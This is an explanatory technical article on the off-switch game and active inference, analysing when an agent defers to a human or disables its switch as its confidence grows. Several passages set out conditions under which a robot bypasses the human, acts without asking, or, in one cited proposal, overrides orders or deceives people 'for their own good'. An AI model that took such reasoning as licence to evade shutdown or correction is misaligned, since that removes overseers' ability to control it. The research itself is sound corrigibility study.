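# Does an active inference agent still defer to humans once it is sure what they want?

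## What is an active inference agent, and where does it keep its uncertainty about human preferences?

Active inference is a theory of how agents perceive, learn and act. An active inference agent has a probabilistic model of its surroundings, which it fits to what it observes. It picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy, a score that is lower for plans expected to bring about preferred outcomes and yield information. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) traces the theory to the mid-2000s, when neuroscientists who already described perception as Bayesian inference (the revision of beliefs by evidence) proposed that action optimises the same objective. The theory has since spread from models of the brain to robotics and machine learning.

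Some proponents of active inference also see it as a route to AI that serves people. Any AI system may be wrong about what people want, and people may then need to correct it or switch it off. A system that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them do so, because their decision carries information it lacks. AI safety researchers have formalized this reasoning in the off-switch game, a one-round model in which a robot acts, shuts itself down or lets a human decide. The reason to defer may weaken as the system becomes more certain. How this affects an active inference agent depends on which part of the agent holds the uncertainty, so this section describes the parts first.

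### The generative model

Active inference agents work from a generative model, a joint probability distribution over the state of the world and the observations it produces. In the common discrete form, the agent needs four ingredients:

- hidden states, which are facts about the world that the agent cannot observe directly, together with a starting belief about them;
- an observation model, which gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state;
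- a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after each action;
- a preference distribution, which is a probability distribution over outcomes and encodes what the agent aims for.

A standard laboratory example is the T-maze, where a reward lies in the left or right arm and a cue elsewhere in the maze shows which. *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* represents the whole task with a table linking eight hidden states to seven observations, a transition table for each of four actions, and a list of preferences that strongly favours finding the reward.

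Words such as "believes" and "prefers" name parts of this model and do not imply that the agent has experiences. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, map them onto the distinction philosophers draw between beliefs and desires. The agent's belief is its current probability distribution over hidden states, and its desire is the preference distribution. An agent can therefore believe it is in one situation while preferring observations that belong to another, and this mismatch drives its choice of plan.

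Belief updating follows Bayes' rule. Write $b(s)$ for the probability that the agent gives to hidden state $s$. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief is

$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

The sum carries the old belief forward through the transition model, and the factor in front reweights each state by how well it explains the observation. Suppose a hiker at a fork thinks the left and right paths are equally likely to be the correct one, and then asks a passer-by who gives correct directions four times in five. If the passer-by points left, her probability for the left path rises to 0.8. If a second, equally reliable passer-by independently agrees, it rises to 0.94. In large models the exact calculation takes too much computation, so the agent approximates it by minimising a quantity called variational free energy. Nothing below depends on whether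 the calculation is exact or approximate.

### Expected free energy

Plans concern observations that have not happened yet, so the agent needs a score that averages over them. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, gives its most common form, which for a plan $\pi$ is

$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\ln \tilde P(o)\big]}_{\text{pragmatic value}} \; - \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s\mid\pi)\big]\Big]}_{\text{epistemic value}}.$$

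Here $Q(o\mid\pi)$ is the agent's prediction of what it will observe if it follows the plan, and $\tilde P(o)$ is the preference distribution. Pragmatic value is the average log probability of the predicted outcomes under that distribution, so it is high when the plan should lead to outcomes the agent prefers. Epistemic value compares the belief about hidden states that the agent would hold after the observation, $Q(s\mid o,\pi)$, with the belief it would hold without it, $Q(s\mid\pi)$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two beliefs differ, in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). $G$ subtracts both values, so the best plan has the lowest $G$. The agent scores a longer plan by adding up the scores of its steps.

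*An active inference theory of wine tasting and expertise* gives an everyday example of the trade-off. A taster deciding whether to swirl and sniff again weighs what another sniff might reveal about the wine against the aromas the taster expects from it.

Suppose the hiker is back at the fork and thinks left and right are equally likely to be correct. She can rest on a bench or walk over to a signpost that is always accurate. She looks one step ahead, and her preference distribution gives 0.4 to being rested, 0.3 to seeing a sign that points left, and 0.3 to seeing one that points right. Resting has a pragmatic value of $\ln 0.4 = -0.92$ and teaches her nothing, so $G = 0.92$. Reading the sign has a pragmatic value of $\ln 0.3 = -1.20$ whichever way it points, but it also tells her which of two equally likely paths is correct, which is worth $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats. This gives $G = 1.20 - 0.69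 = 0.51$, which is lower, so she reads the sign even though being rested is the outcome she likes best.

Many active inference agents sample a plan with probability proportional to $\exp(-\gamma G)$, where $G$ is the plan's score. The policy precision, $\gamma$, sets how consistently the agent picks the plan with the lowest score. The hiker reads the sign 60% of the time at $\gamma = 1$ and 88% of the time at $\gamma = 5$, but the ranking of the plans stays the same.

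An agent using this score values information even when it cannot foresee a use for it. The hiker looked no further than the sign, so her score included no benefit from knowing the way, but it still included the value of the information. Wilson and colleagues show the same thing in a simplified T-maze. Their agent plans one step at a time and cannot foresee how the cue will help, but the cue still scores highest because it yields one bit. An ordinary reward maximiser values information only for the better choices it allows later. Wei shows how these two ways of valuing information are related. Expected free energy, in its usual form, scores later steps as if the agent would not revise its beliefs along the way. This undervalues looking before acting, and the epistemic term makes up for part of the loss. The term can also overcorrect, so that the agent gathers information at the expense of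 its task. An active inference agent may therefore consult a human for the information itself, which a pure reward maximiser would not count as a benefit.

### Preferences in place of rewards

Most AI research on decision-making starts from a reward, a number that the agent tries to maximise. Active inference has no separate reward, but the logarithm of the preference distribution plays the same role. Given a reward function $R(o)$, a designer can set $\tilde P(o) \propto \exp(R(o))$. Then $\ln \tilde P(o)$ equals $R(o)$ plus a constant that is the same for every plan, so maximising pragmatic value means maximising expected reward. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) also show, in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, that expected free energy behaves like the negative of a value function, which reinforcement learning (learning from reward) uses to estimate future reward.

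Experiments support this for simple tasks. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, used FrozenLake, a small grid where the agent must reach a goal and avoid a hole without knowing at first which is where. They set the log preference at +4 nats for the goal and −4 for the hole, so the agent treats the goal as $e^8$, or about 3,000, times more probable than the hole. It scored 99.9 out of 100 on average. With flat preferences the same agent scored 50, because it learns as much about the layout from finding the hole as from finding the goal. When they translated a range of rewards into preferences, the active inference agent and a Bayesian reinforcement learner behaved almost identically.

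This equivalence lets us apply results about reward-maximising robots to active inference. The epistemic term is the exception, so any difference between the two kinds of agent must come from that term or from how the agent picks among scored plans. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) note in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that the literature has paid hardly any attention to the practical question of how to specify the preference distribution. In their grid-world tests, agents given intermediate goals performed best but ended up knowing less about how their world worked.

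### Two places for uncertainty about human preferences

If an agent is supposed to serve a human but does not know what the human wants, its designer can represent that uncertainty in the hidden states or in the preference distribution. The two choices produce agents that learn different things. This contrast follows from comparing the definitions, though no published result states it in these terms.

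In the hidden-state version, what the human wants is one more fact about the world that the agent cannot see. Call it $\theta$. The agent holds a probability distribution over $\theta$ and updates it by Bayes' rule on whatever the human says and does. Its preference distribution is fixed and simple: it favours outcomes in which the human is satisfied. If the agent gives probability $p$ to its proposed action being good for the human, the pragmatic value of simply taking the action is

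$$p \ln \tilde P(\text{satisfied}) + (1-p)\ln \tilde P(\text{dissatisfied}).$$

The number $p$ is the agent's confidence. In this version, asking the human a question has epistemic value because the answer shifts the agent's belief about $\theta$.

In the learned-preference version, the agent doesn't know the parameters of its own preference distribution and estimates them by counting outcomes. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021) gives a procedure in which every possible outcome starts with a count of one, so all outcomes are equally preferred. After each episode, the agent adds to the count of each outcome it encountered, scaled by a learning rate. The preferred probability of outcome $i$ is then its share of the total, $c_i / \sum_k c_k$. The counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over the preferences.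 With three outcomes, a learning rate of one and five encounters with the same outcome, the counts are 6, 1 and 1, and that outcome's preferred probability is 6/8 = 0.75.

Under this rule, the agent comes to prefer what it usually encounters, without any reference to humans. In FrozenLake, Sajid, Ball and colleagues removed all preset preferences and let the agent learn them by counting what it observed. In one set of runs, it fell into holes early, which ended the episodes and increased the counts for holes. When the agent could also learn how its world produced observations, it explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole. By the theory's standards, this agent is a success because it has settled into consistent behaviour. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues found that the precision of such preferences depends on how stable the environment is. In a constant FrozenLake, the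 agent formed precise preferences and stayed in a small part of the grid. When the layout kept changing, the agent's preferences remained uncertain and it continued exploring.

To see the difference, suppose a waiter does not know whether a customer wants tea or coffee. In the hidden-state version, the waiter aims to satisfy customers but is unsure which drink will satisfy this one. In the learned-preference version, the waiter is unsure what to aim for, keeps a tally of drinks served, and after serving enough tea comes to aim at serving tea. The customer's complaints affect the tally only if someone chooses to count them.

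Shin and colleagues have the agent learn its preference distribution from an expert's demonstrations instead of its own history, which brings its preferences closer to the human's. But once the agent has learned from the demonstrations, the resulting distribution is simply what it prefers. The model has no separate variable for what the human really wants, so the agent has nothing against which to find its own preferences mistaken.

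The hidden-state version can also use counts. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) describes agents that keep their preferences over observations fixed and accumulate counts in the observation model to learn which states produce the preferred observation. An agent that serves a human would, in this version, learn which situations satisfy the human while always preferring that the human be satisfied. The two versions can therefore be distinguished by whether evidence changes the agent's beliefs or its aims, but not by whether the agent uses counts.

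AI safety researchers have mostly studied the hidden-state arrangement. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), also called an assistance game, a human and a robot share the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot always pursues that reward, and all its uncertainty concerns a fact about the human. This is the hidden-state version with "reward" in place of "log preference". The off-switch game has the same structure, and so does the question of what happens to deference once the uncertainty is gone. From here on, uncertainty about human preferences means uncertainty about a hidden state unless otherwise noted.

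### Confidence is not precision

Active inference papers call any sharply peaked distribution "precise", so "the agent has precise preferences" can be misread as "the agent is sure what the human wants". In the hidden-state version, these are separate quantities. Confidence $p$ is part of the agent's beliefs, while preference precision, λ, is part of its aims. λ measures how sharply the preference distribution is peaked, meaning how much the agent cares about the difference between a satisfied human and a dissatisfied one. Raising λ multiplies every log preference by the same factor. Torresan and colleagues make a similar distinction within the agent's aims, between soft and hard goals.

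Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, divide the log preference by a temperature τ, which is 1/λ, and prove that this selects the same plans as multiplying the information terms by τ. The scale of the preferences therefore determines how many nats of information a given improvement in outcome is worth. In their own agents, which learn to swing up pendulums and similar devices, the log preference for the goal is about 7 nats higher than for everything else, while the answer to a single yes-or-no question is worth at most 0.69 nats.

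A change in either quantity can make the hiker prefer resting to reading the signpost. If she becomes 95% sure of the left path, she can learn only 0.20 nats from the sign on average, so she prefers to rest. If she instead stays at even odds but cares nearly four times as strongly (λ of about 3.8), her preferences become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and she prefers resting by the same margin by which she preferred the sign before.

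| Hiker's belief about the path | Preferences (rested, sign left, sign right) | G of resting | G of reading the sign | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% left | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.51 | read |
| 95% left | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.92 | 1.01 | rest |
| 50% left | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.92 | rest |

An observer who sees an agent stop consulting its human cannot tell why from that alone. The agent may have learned what the human wants, or it may have had strong preferences all along and never considered the human's answer worth the delay.

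### Deference, corrigibility and resolved uncertainty

An agent defers when it could act on its own but instead proposes an action and leaves the human free to stop it. Asking a question is not enough, because the agent can still do as it likes after hearing the answer. Corrigibility is the broader property of accepting correction or shutdown by one's operators. An agent that defers because deferring happens to score best is not necessarily corrigible, since a corrigible agent would accept shutdown even when another option scored better.

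An agent has resolved its uncertainty about what the human wants when its belief $p$ is close to zero or one. Epistemic value shrinks as the agent becomes more certain, because it can't expect an observation to remove more uncertainty than it has. The ceiling is 0.69 nats at even odds, 0.06 at 99% confidence, and below 0.01 at 99.9%. Nuijten and de Vries saw something comparable as their pendulum agent learned how its world worked. By the tenth episode, the information terms contributed only about 0.03 nats per step, and the preference governed the plan.

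An agent can run out of evidence before its uncertainty is resolved. With nobody left to ask, it may remain at $p = 0.7$, still unsure but expecting to learn nothing more. Resolution means only that the agent is sure, so a resolved agent can still be wrong. If it began with a misspecified prior, one that leaves out or badly misjudges what the human wants, more evidence can make it surer of the wrong answer.

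### Active inference as an alignment proposal

Da Costa and colleagues give the fullest proposal for aligned AI along these lines. They define an agent's well-being as the log evidence for its own model of the world, which is roughly how well events match what the agent expects and prefers, and they define harm as the negative of that. An "empathetic" AI infers the world models of the people around it, including their preferences, from what they do, and estimates how well they are faring. Its own preference distribution favours low harm to them. This is the hidden-state version, in which the agent has to infer the human's condition but is given its basic aim in advance. The agent can learn further preferences from experience, but only ones that serve that aim.

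They expect the design to make the agent curious and cautious. It should ask clarifying questions, because it scores plans partly by how much they reduce ambiguity about the people it serves. It should also avoid outcomes to which its preferences assign low probability. They expect it to learn to follow orders as well, because disobeying people tends to harm them in the technical sense.

That guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Da Costa and colleagues say that such an agent would do what makes people better off "even if these explicitly order otherwise", and that a benevolent agent might deceive people for their own good. They suggest limiting what the agent can do until it understands people well enough. Their agent asks questions but need not defer, and the proposed limits would end at about the point where its uncertainty is resolved. The proposal is also a sketch, since agents that can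 represent people whose world models differ from their own do not yet exist in the form it requires.

*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) instead proposes that large language models write out each part of the generative model in ordinary language, so that people could read and edit an agent's beliefs and preferences separately. Many such agents would form a hierarchy in which preferences pass from higher levels to lower ones, with human values at the outermost layer. People would tell the agents most of what they want, so the agents would have less to infer.

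Wen also asserts, without a derivation or experiment, that the drive to minimise surprise promotes corrigibility. The inference is doubtful. A correction surprises an agent that expected to finish its task, and the agent can reduce that surprise by revising its model, which is the response Wen has in mind. But active inference agents also act to bring about the observations they prefer, so an agent that prefers finished tasks can reduce its expected surprise just as well by preventing interruptions. Which of these it does depends on its preferences and its beliefs about the person interrupting.

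## Why would an uncertain agent let itself be switched off?

An agent that is unsure what a person wants can learn from her decision to switch it off, so it has a reason to leave the off switch within her reach. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this reasoning in a form simple enough to solve. The paper responds to a worry that co-author Stuart Russell sums up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent with almost any fixed goal does worse at it once switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if nobody gave it a survival instinct.

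### The moves and the payoffs

The game has two players, a robot and a human, and concerns a single action that the robot could take. The action has some utility $U$ for the human. She knows $U$ but cannot write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's goal is to produce as much utility for her as it can. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act without leaving her a chance to stop it, for instance by disabling the switch. She then gets $U$.
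- It can propose the action and wait. She gets $U$ if she allows the action and 0 if she switches the robot off.
- It can shut itself down, which gives her 0.

Waiting is deference. Write $\pi$ for the probability that the human allows the action, which may depend on $U$. Waiting is then worth $\mathbb{E}[\pi U]$ on average. On its own, the robot can get the better of $\mathbb{E}[U]$, by acting, and 0, by shutting down. Its incentive to defer is the difference:

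$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi U] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0).$$

If Δ is positive, the robot waits. If Δ is negative, it acts when $\mathbb{E}[U]$ is above zero and shuts itself down when $\mathbb{E}[U]$ is below zero.

An uncertain agent gains from deferring only if the human's decision depends on $U$. If switch-offs came at random, the expected result of waiting would be a weighted average of the results of acting and shutting down, so waiting could not beat the better of the two.

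### A human who never errs

A perfectly rational human allows the action if $U$ is positive and stops it if $U$ is negative. By waiting, the robot gets all of the good outcomes and none of the bad ones. By acting it would get the bad ones too, and by shutting down it would forgo the good ones. Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks both signs of $U$ are possible. This is Theorem 1, and the size of the incentive is

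$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\big\}.$$

The first quantity is the benefit the robot would lose by shutting down, and the second is the harm it would do by acting. The reasoning is the same as for the standard decision theory result that free information cannot make a good decision-maker's choices worse on average.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the theorem with an example from Russell. An assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice and thinks its utility to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves 60% of the time, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If Rob instead puts the range at −10 to 90, it is 90% sure she would like the hotel. Booking without asking is then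 worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob still asks, but its gain from asking has shrunk from 8 to 0.5.

### A human who sometimes errs

A robot that already knows $U$ cannot learn anything from the human's decision, so waiting only adds a chance that she gets it wrong. If the action is good ($U > 0$), she may stop it, and $\Delta = -U(1-\pi)$. If it is bad ($U < 0$), she may allow it, and $\Delta = U\pi$. Both expressions are zero if she never errs and negative if she might. So a robot that is certain of $U$ waits only for a perfectly rational human (Corollary 1), and even then it gains nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to put an off switch within the toddler's reach.

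Theorem 2 covers the ground in between, where the robot is unsure and the human is fallible. It assumes that the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The incentive is then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'] - |\mu| \Pr(\text{correction}),$$

where $\pi'$ is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as $U$ rises. A correction is a decision by the human that overrules the robot's best guess.

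The proof uses the fact that, for a normal distribution, $\mathbb{E}[\pi U] = \mu\,\mathbb{E}[\pi] + \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi']$. If $\mu$ is positive, the robot's alternative to waiting is to act, which is worth $\mu$. Subtracting that leaves $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi']$ minus $\mu$ times the probability that she stops the action. If $\mu$ is negative, the alternative is to shut down, and the subtracted term is $|\mu|$ times the probability that she lets the action go ahead. The second term of the theorem is therefore the robot's expected loss if she corrected it at random, and the first is its gain from her corrections depending on $U$.

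Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a fallible human with the curve $\pi = 1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, under which she errs mostly when little is at stake. A larger β means a more erratic human. Suppose β is 1 and the robot's average estimate of $U$ is also 1. If the standard deviation of its estimate is 2, Δ is 0.56 − 0.35 = 0.21, so the robot waits. If the standard deviation is 0.5 and everything else is the same, Δ is 0.05 − 0.28 = −0.23, so it acts.

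### Throwing out a box of papers

When $U$ has only two possible values, the trade-off reduces to comparing two probabilities. Suppose a household robot is clearing an attic and finds a box of old papers. Throwing the box out is worth +1 if the owner wants it gone and −1 if she wants to keep it, and shutdown is worth 0. The robot's confidence that she wants it gone is $p$. If the robot asks, she chooses correctly with probability $r$, her reliability, which is between one half and one.

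When the robot waits, the owner gets +1 if she wants the box gone and says so, which has probability $pr$. She gets −1 if she wants to keep it but approves by mistake, which has probability $(1-p)(1-r)$. Waiting is therefore worth

$$pr - (1-p)(1-r) = p + r - 1,$$

while acting is worth $p-(1-p) = 2p-1$. Subtracting the better of $2p-1$ and 0 from the value of waiting gives

$$\Delta = r - \max(p,\, 1-p).$$

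The last term is the probability that the robot's best guess is right. The robot defers exactly when the human is more likely to be right than that guess is.

| Confidence $p$ | Reliability $r$ | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Δ | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | wait |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | wait |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.85 | −0.05 | act |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | wait |
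| 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 | shut down |

Theorem 1 and Corollary 1 are the extreme cases of this rule. If $r = 1$, Δ cannot be negative, whatever the robot believes. If $p = 1$, Δ is $r - 1$, which is negative for any owner who might err.

The rule also depends on equal stakes. If throwing out papers that the owner wanted has a payoff of $-9$ instead of $-1$, then at $p = 0.95$ and $r = 0.9$ acting has an expected payoff of 0.5 and waiting 0.81. The robot waits even though its confidence exceeds the owner's reliability, because her decision protects against the worse mistake.

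### The cost of excess uncertainty

Giving a robot more doubt than the evidence supports can make it more inclined to defer but less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this in a model of a designer who builds a robot for customers she has never met. The customers' utilities follow a normal distribution, and each customer gives the robot a noisy estimate of her own. The designer can program the robot to treat this estimate as noisier than it really is. Doing so increased Δ, but the robot produced the most utility when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra doubt reduced utility more when the robot had more actions to choose from, because a robot that knows little about what people want is also bad at deciding what to propose.

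The attic robot example shows the same loss. Suppose the evidence supports a confidence of 0.95 and the owner is right only 60% of the time. A robot that trusts the evidence acts, which is worth 0.9. If the designer holds its confidence at 0.5, it waits, which is worth only 0.55. Permanent artificial doubt would keep the robot deferring, but it would leave the owner with lost papers and a cluttered attic.

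Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that their model is limited because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about $U$. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its switch, learn from those sources and then decide whether to act. They left this possibility to later work, along with robots that have a wrong model of the human.

### Other kinds of human error

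The normal distribution and the smooth error curve are convenient, but neither is especially realistic. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, replaced both. With only two options, every error consists in choosing the worse one. They therefore modelled a fallible human as someone who maximises her utility with some probability and otherwise minimises it. Let $g$ be the average gain if the action is good and $\ell$ the average loss if it is bad, and let $r_+$ and $r_-$ be the human's reliability in those two cases. The value of waiting is then

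$$p\,r_+\,g - (1-p)(1-r_-)\,\ell.$$

The attic rule is the special case in which the gain and the loss are both 1 and the human is equally reliable about good and bad actions.

An awkward consequence of separating the two reliabilities is that the robot can be more willing to consult an owner who is less likely to stop it. Suppose the robot is 80% confident that a box should go. A lenient owner approves 99% of the boxes that should go but catches only half of those she would want to keep. She is right 89% of the time, more often than the robot would be alone, so the robot waits for her. A nervous owner catches 99% of the boxes worth keeping but also blocks half of those that should go. She is right only 60% of the time, so the robot goes ahead without her.

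Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that it is counterintuitive for a human to minimise her own utility, and that Wängberg and colleagues' robot never learns from her. The first objection has little force when there are only two options, because minimising utility then just means choosing the worse one by mistake. A more serious limit is that the formula lets the human's error rate depend on whether the action is good or bad, but not on how good or bad it is. If people err mostly when little is at stake, waiting is worth more than the formula implies.

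Benavoli and colleagues model a human who compares options with some random noise in her judgment, and a robot that estimates her utilities from her past choices. They again find that, with a fallible human, the robot defers only if it is uncertain. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which robots learned from 30 noisy choices each. Robots that reduced what they had learned to a single best estimate never deferred, even though they had the same evidence as robots that kept a probability distribution. A designer can therefore accidentally remove a robot's reason to defer by choosing a learning method that does not represent uncertainty. If asking the human carries any penalty, a robot that is certain of her utilities will not defer even if she never errs.

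A person can also look unreliable because she has to choose between options she cannot compare. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes this problem. She may pick one option today and the other tomorrow, and the robot treats the reversal as an error. This lowers its estimate of her reliability and weakens its reason to defer. The proposed remedy is to let people answer that they cannot rank the options.

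### Agents that avoid information, and answers that mislead

Neth raises two further objections. The first is that some agents may refuse free information. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never hurts an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Agents built on other decision theories may refuse it. For example, an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to look, because the evidence could mislead it. An agent that doubts its own updating may also refuse, and Neth thinks advanced agents should have such doubts, because exact updating in large models is computationally intractable and physical systems malfunction.

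A referee suggested that designers could avoid building risk-averse agents. Neth replies that many people are risk-averse and may want machines that are too. The worry about updating applies mainly to large models. The attic robot has only two hypotheses and one answer to process, so it can apply Bayes' rule exactly.

The second objection is that human answers can misrepresent what people want. In the hotel example where Rob is 90% confident, asking gains only 0.5. A mistaken refusal loses a stay worth 45 on average, so if more than about 1.2% of Alice's answers are wrong, Rob does better to book without asking. The errors could come from a bad phone line, a lie or self-deception. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already allowed for human error in Theorem 2, but the example shows how little error is enough to make asking the worse choice once an agent is confident.

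Neth also separates learning from deferring, which are the same thing in Theorem 1. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and then decide for itself, listening would never hurt, but deferring commits Rob to doing what she says. In the attic, suppose the robot is 95% confident that it should throw out the box and the owner is 90% reliable. Her refusal lowers its confidence to 68%, so if it were free to overrule her, it would still throw out the box.

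Neth accepts that a robot with reasonable starting beliefs should not defer to someone who is probably wrong. But with strange starting beliefs, the same calculation leads the robot to ignore people who are right. The off-switch game was appealing because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly in advance, since the robot would defer whenever it was wrong. Once humans can err, designers have to get the robot's starting beliefs right instead, and Neth sees no reason to think this is easier.

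Neth also considers the reply that such failures would be rare. But a single failure could be irreversible, as in Russell's example of a climate intervention that permanently turns the sky orange, and misleading answers are common in ordinary life. The argument about priors is the stronger objection because it applies however rare the failures are.

### What the robot knows and the human does not

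Theorem 1 also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption but keep the human perfectly rational. In their main example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works with the old version or the new one, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs:

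| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user cannot tell which code she is approving. On version 1.0 she would lose 1 on average by approving, so she refuses. On version 2.0 she would gain 2 on average, so she approves. The average payoff over all four cases is 1. The assistant does better by running the old-version code immediately and asking only about the new-version code, which raises the average to 1.75. Under this policy, which is the best possible, the assistant bypasses the user half the time, even though she never makes a mistake.

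The assistant can always defer without loss if the user knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Garber and colleagues show that giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always defers when the user can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, it defers only half the time, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Letting the two exchange short messages can also reduce deference, although an assistant that can tell the user everything it has observed can always defer without loss.

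In all these examples the assistant bypasses the user because doing so serves her better. Garber and colleagues argue that this can still be a problem, because a payoff function may not capture everything she wants, and an assistant that avoids shutdown to maximise an incomplete one may harm her. They leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) uses a warehouse robot to show that asking for approval can itself convey information. The robot detects that a shelf bracket is failing and that a fast grasp would bring down the whole stack, but the operator cannot see this. She thinks there is a 30% chance of such a hazard, in which case the grasp is worth −840 to her on average, and otherwise it is worth +430. Its expected value is therefore +49, so she would approve if asked. The robot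 foresees this, and because asking carries a penalty of 100, it grasps without asking and topples the stack. But if both understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, the request is a warning and she stops the grasp. When the bracket is failing, this shared understanding changes the operator from always wrong to always right, so human reliability, which the attic example treats as a fixed number, depends partly on what people take a request to mean.

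Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, addresses the problems of private information and human error by giving the agent a separate reward for waiting, which outweighs the reward for its ordinary task. The agent then waits regardless of who holds the information or how unreliable the human is, but uncertainty is no longer its reason for waiting.

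## How does the off-switch game change when the agent minimises expected free energy?

Every part of the off-switch game has a counterpart in active inference, so most of the game carries over unchanged. But active inference also adds epistemic value, which gives the robot a reason to seek even information it has no use for. No published work appears to combine the two theories, so the translation and the scores below are derived from the definitions in each literature, not taken from published findings.

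### Translating the game

| Off-switch game | Active inference | Attic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of an outcome, $U$ | Log preference for the outcome, $\lambda U$ plus a constant | $+\lambda$, $-\lambda$ or 0 |
| Belief about $U$ | Belief about a hidden state θ, what the human wants | $p$, the probability that the owner wants the box gone |
| Human noise, β | Precision of the mapping from her preferences to her behaviour, 1/β | $r$, her reliability |
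| Expected utility | Pragmatic value | $\lambda$ times the expected payoff |
| Value of the information in her decision | The same value, plus epistemic value | $\lambda$ times the benefit of her corrections, plus $I$ nats |
| Choosing the option with the highest expected utility | Choosing the plan with the lowest $G$ | act, wait or shut down |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the fallible human with an error curve. The same curve is the choice rule of an active inference agent that samples its policy, with policy precision 1/β and two options worth $U$ and 0. The robot can therefore model its owner as another such agent that usually picks the better option. When an action is worth +1 or −1, a reliability of 0.8 corresponds to a precision of about 1.4, and a reliability of 0.9 to about 2.2.

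Two details of the model can accidentally remove the robot's reason to defer. One is the constant in the first row. Log probabilities are never positive, so every extra scored step makes a plan look worse. With λ = 1 and the attic's three outcomes, an idle step worsens the score by 1.4 nats, twice the most that a yes-or-no answer can yield. All three plans must therefore cover the same number of steps, or the robot will avoid waiting just because it takes longer.

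The robot's choice also depends on whether it models the link between the owner's decision and what she wants. Suppose $p$ is 0.7 and $r$ is 0.8, and the robot treats "what the owner wants" and "whether she lets me act" as independent. It expects her to approve 62% of the time and expects approved actions to be worth 0.4 on average, so it values waiting at only 0.25. The correct value is 0.5, because she is more likely to approve when the action is good. Acting immediately is worth 0.4, so this robot goes ahead without her. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) avoids this kind of error by combining all hidden factors into one, which preserves the dependencies between them.

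### If the robot never sees the result

Suppose the attic robot sends the box away and never finds out whether the owner was pleased. It can't observe her satisfaction, so it has to average its log preferences over its belief about what she wants. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, score actions that end a task in the same way, and give them no epistemic value. Writing the scores as $-G$, so that higher is better, and dropping the shared constant gives:

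- acting: $\lambda(2p-1)$
- shutting down: $0$
- waiting: $\lambda(p+r-1) + I$

Here $I$ is the information that the owner's decision carries about what she wants. Write $h(x) = -x\ln x - (1-x)\ln(1-x)$ for the uncertainty, in nats, of an event with probability $x$. Then

$$I = h\big(pr + (1-p)(1-r)\big) - h(r).$$

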